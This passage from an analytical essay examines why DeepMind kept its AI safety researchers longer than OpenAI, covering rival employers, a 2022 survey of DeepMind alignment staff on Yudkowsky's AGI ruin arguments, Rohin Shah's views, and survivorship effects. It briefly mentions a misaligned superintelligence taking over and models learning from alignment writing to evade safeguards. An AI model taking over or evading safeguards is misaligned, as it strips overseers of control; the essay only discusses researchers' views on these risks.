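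If a lack of local rivals had kept people at DeepMind, more of them should have left once rivals arrived. Departures do seem to have risen across the company. Nolan reports that Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI gained the most as DeepMind's share of hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell. Within the safety team, the known departures were too few to show a rise, and Turner, Chughtai and Engels did not leave for Anthropic or the institute.

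### Views of the risk

The two laboratories may also have recruited people with different opinions. A researcher who thinks companies can make AI safe by steady work will probably put up with more from an employer than a researcher who expects disaster by default. In 2022, DeepMind's alignment team published unusually detailed evidence of its opinions in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Eight members, out of perhaps 20 to 25 people on the two alignment teams, rated Eliezer Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone.

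| Overall response | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Mostly agreed | A superintelligence with the wrong goals could easily take over; training a system on a goal does not guarantee that it will adopt that goal |
| Divided | The world cannot cooperate to avoid building AGI; a system's abilities will spread to new situations further than its good behaviour does |
| Mostly disagreed | Somebody must use AGI for a "pivotal act", a drastic step that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one; humanity needs the kind of plan Yudkowsky has in mind in order to survive |

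These researchers took the danger very seriously but were more hopeful than Yudkowsky about what people could do. One thought Western AI laboratories could feasibly cooperate, and that this might provide enough time. Another expected interpretability to help prevent systems that plan to harm people. Someone with these hopes has good reasons to stay at a laboratory and work on the problem.

The survey has some weaknesses. Respondents often agreed with an argument as Yudkowsky stated it but thought it mattered less than he did, and the single rating for each argument did not separate agreement from importance. Some respondents rated his original text and others rated a short summary. The answers were anonymous, and the team sorted them separately for each argument, so outsiders cannot check whether the most hopeful members stayed longest.

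Rohin Shah, who leads the team, told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in a December 2025 interview that he thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible enough to justify a great deal of work, but that he knows of no compelling argument that it will happen by default. Developers currently train models on tasks that last a week at most, so he expects the models to learn to seek quick rewards rather than form ambitious long-term plans. He also expects researchers to foresee many of the problems and be able to work on them in advance.

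Shah's view of companies may matter more for retention than his view of AI. He advises outsiders to think of an AI company as apathetic, not hostile. A model like Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly damage something else. He believes DeepMind cares about safety but can make only a few such changes at a time. A researcher who thinks this way will probably see a rejected proposal as a practical problem and try again, while someone else might suspect bad faith and resign.

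Shah is also sceptical of firm safety commitments, because the best approach changes as research advances. A few years ago, some researchers wanted to train models on more writing about alignment so that the models could help with the research. Many now want to remove such writing, partly because it could teach a model how to evade safeguards. Leike's team at OpenAI had relied on the company's firm commitment to provide computing power. Someone who shared Shah's view might have been less surprised when OpenAI did not keep that commitment, but would still have needed the computing power.

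The team has also changed who it looks for. Shah told Wiblin that over the previous year or two it had needed more people who want to get an obvious improvement into the product, and fewer who want to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. Product-focused recruits may be more comfortable in a large company, but they joined too recently to explain why Victoria Krakovna and others had stayed since the 2010s.

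OpenAI's safety staff do not seem to have published a comparable survey. The best evidence of their opinions comes from people who resigned, such as Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, while the evidence from DeepMind comes mainly from people who were still there. Comparing the two groups exaggerates any difference in whom the laboratories hired, because people who leave are likely to be more worried than people who stay.

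A simple example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a laboratory hires equal numbers of hopeful and worried researchers, and that 10% of the hopeful ones and 30% of the worried ones leave each year. After four years, the hopeful share of those who remain would be

$$\frac{0.9^4}{0.9^4 + 0.7^4} \approx 73\%$$

A survey at that point would find a mostly hopeful team even though the laboratory had hired no more hopeful people than worried ones.

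People's views can also change because they stay. They hear their colleagues' arguments every day, see how hard it is to change a product, and may want to believe that their work is worthwhile. Irving described a similar effect, groupthink in company safety teams, and said it applied to him too. Shah had worked on AI safety for about eight years by the time of his interview, so his opinions may have changed since he joined DeepMind. A fair test would be to ask new recruits at both laboratories the same questions in their first month and then record how long each of them stayed.

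Leike, Irving, Ngo and Jonathan Uesato all worked on safety or governance at both laboratories, and as far as the dates are known, none stayed at either for more than about four years. DeepMind's team does not all think alike, since Turner spent years there before he resigned in protest.

### How the four explanations rank

The table ranks the explanations by how well the evidence supports each as a cause of DeepMind's higher retention.

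| Rank | Explanation | Laboratory it should have helped | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rival employers | DeepMind, at least until late 2023 | Several leading researchers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, but the timing fits only in part |
| 2 | Exit terms | Both | DeepMind's clauses may have raised its measured retention slightly; OpenAI's terms should have narrowed the gap |
| 3 | Hiring | DeepMind, if its recruits were more hopeful | There is no survey from OpenAI, and the two laboratories shared some recruits |
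| 4 | Pay | OpenAI | Its equity gave staff a stronger reason to stay |

Rival employers probably mattered most in combination with the conflict at OpenAI. Anthropic had been an alternative since 2021, and the conflict gave more of OpenAI's safety researchers a reason to want to work there.
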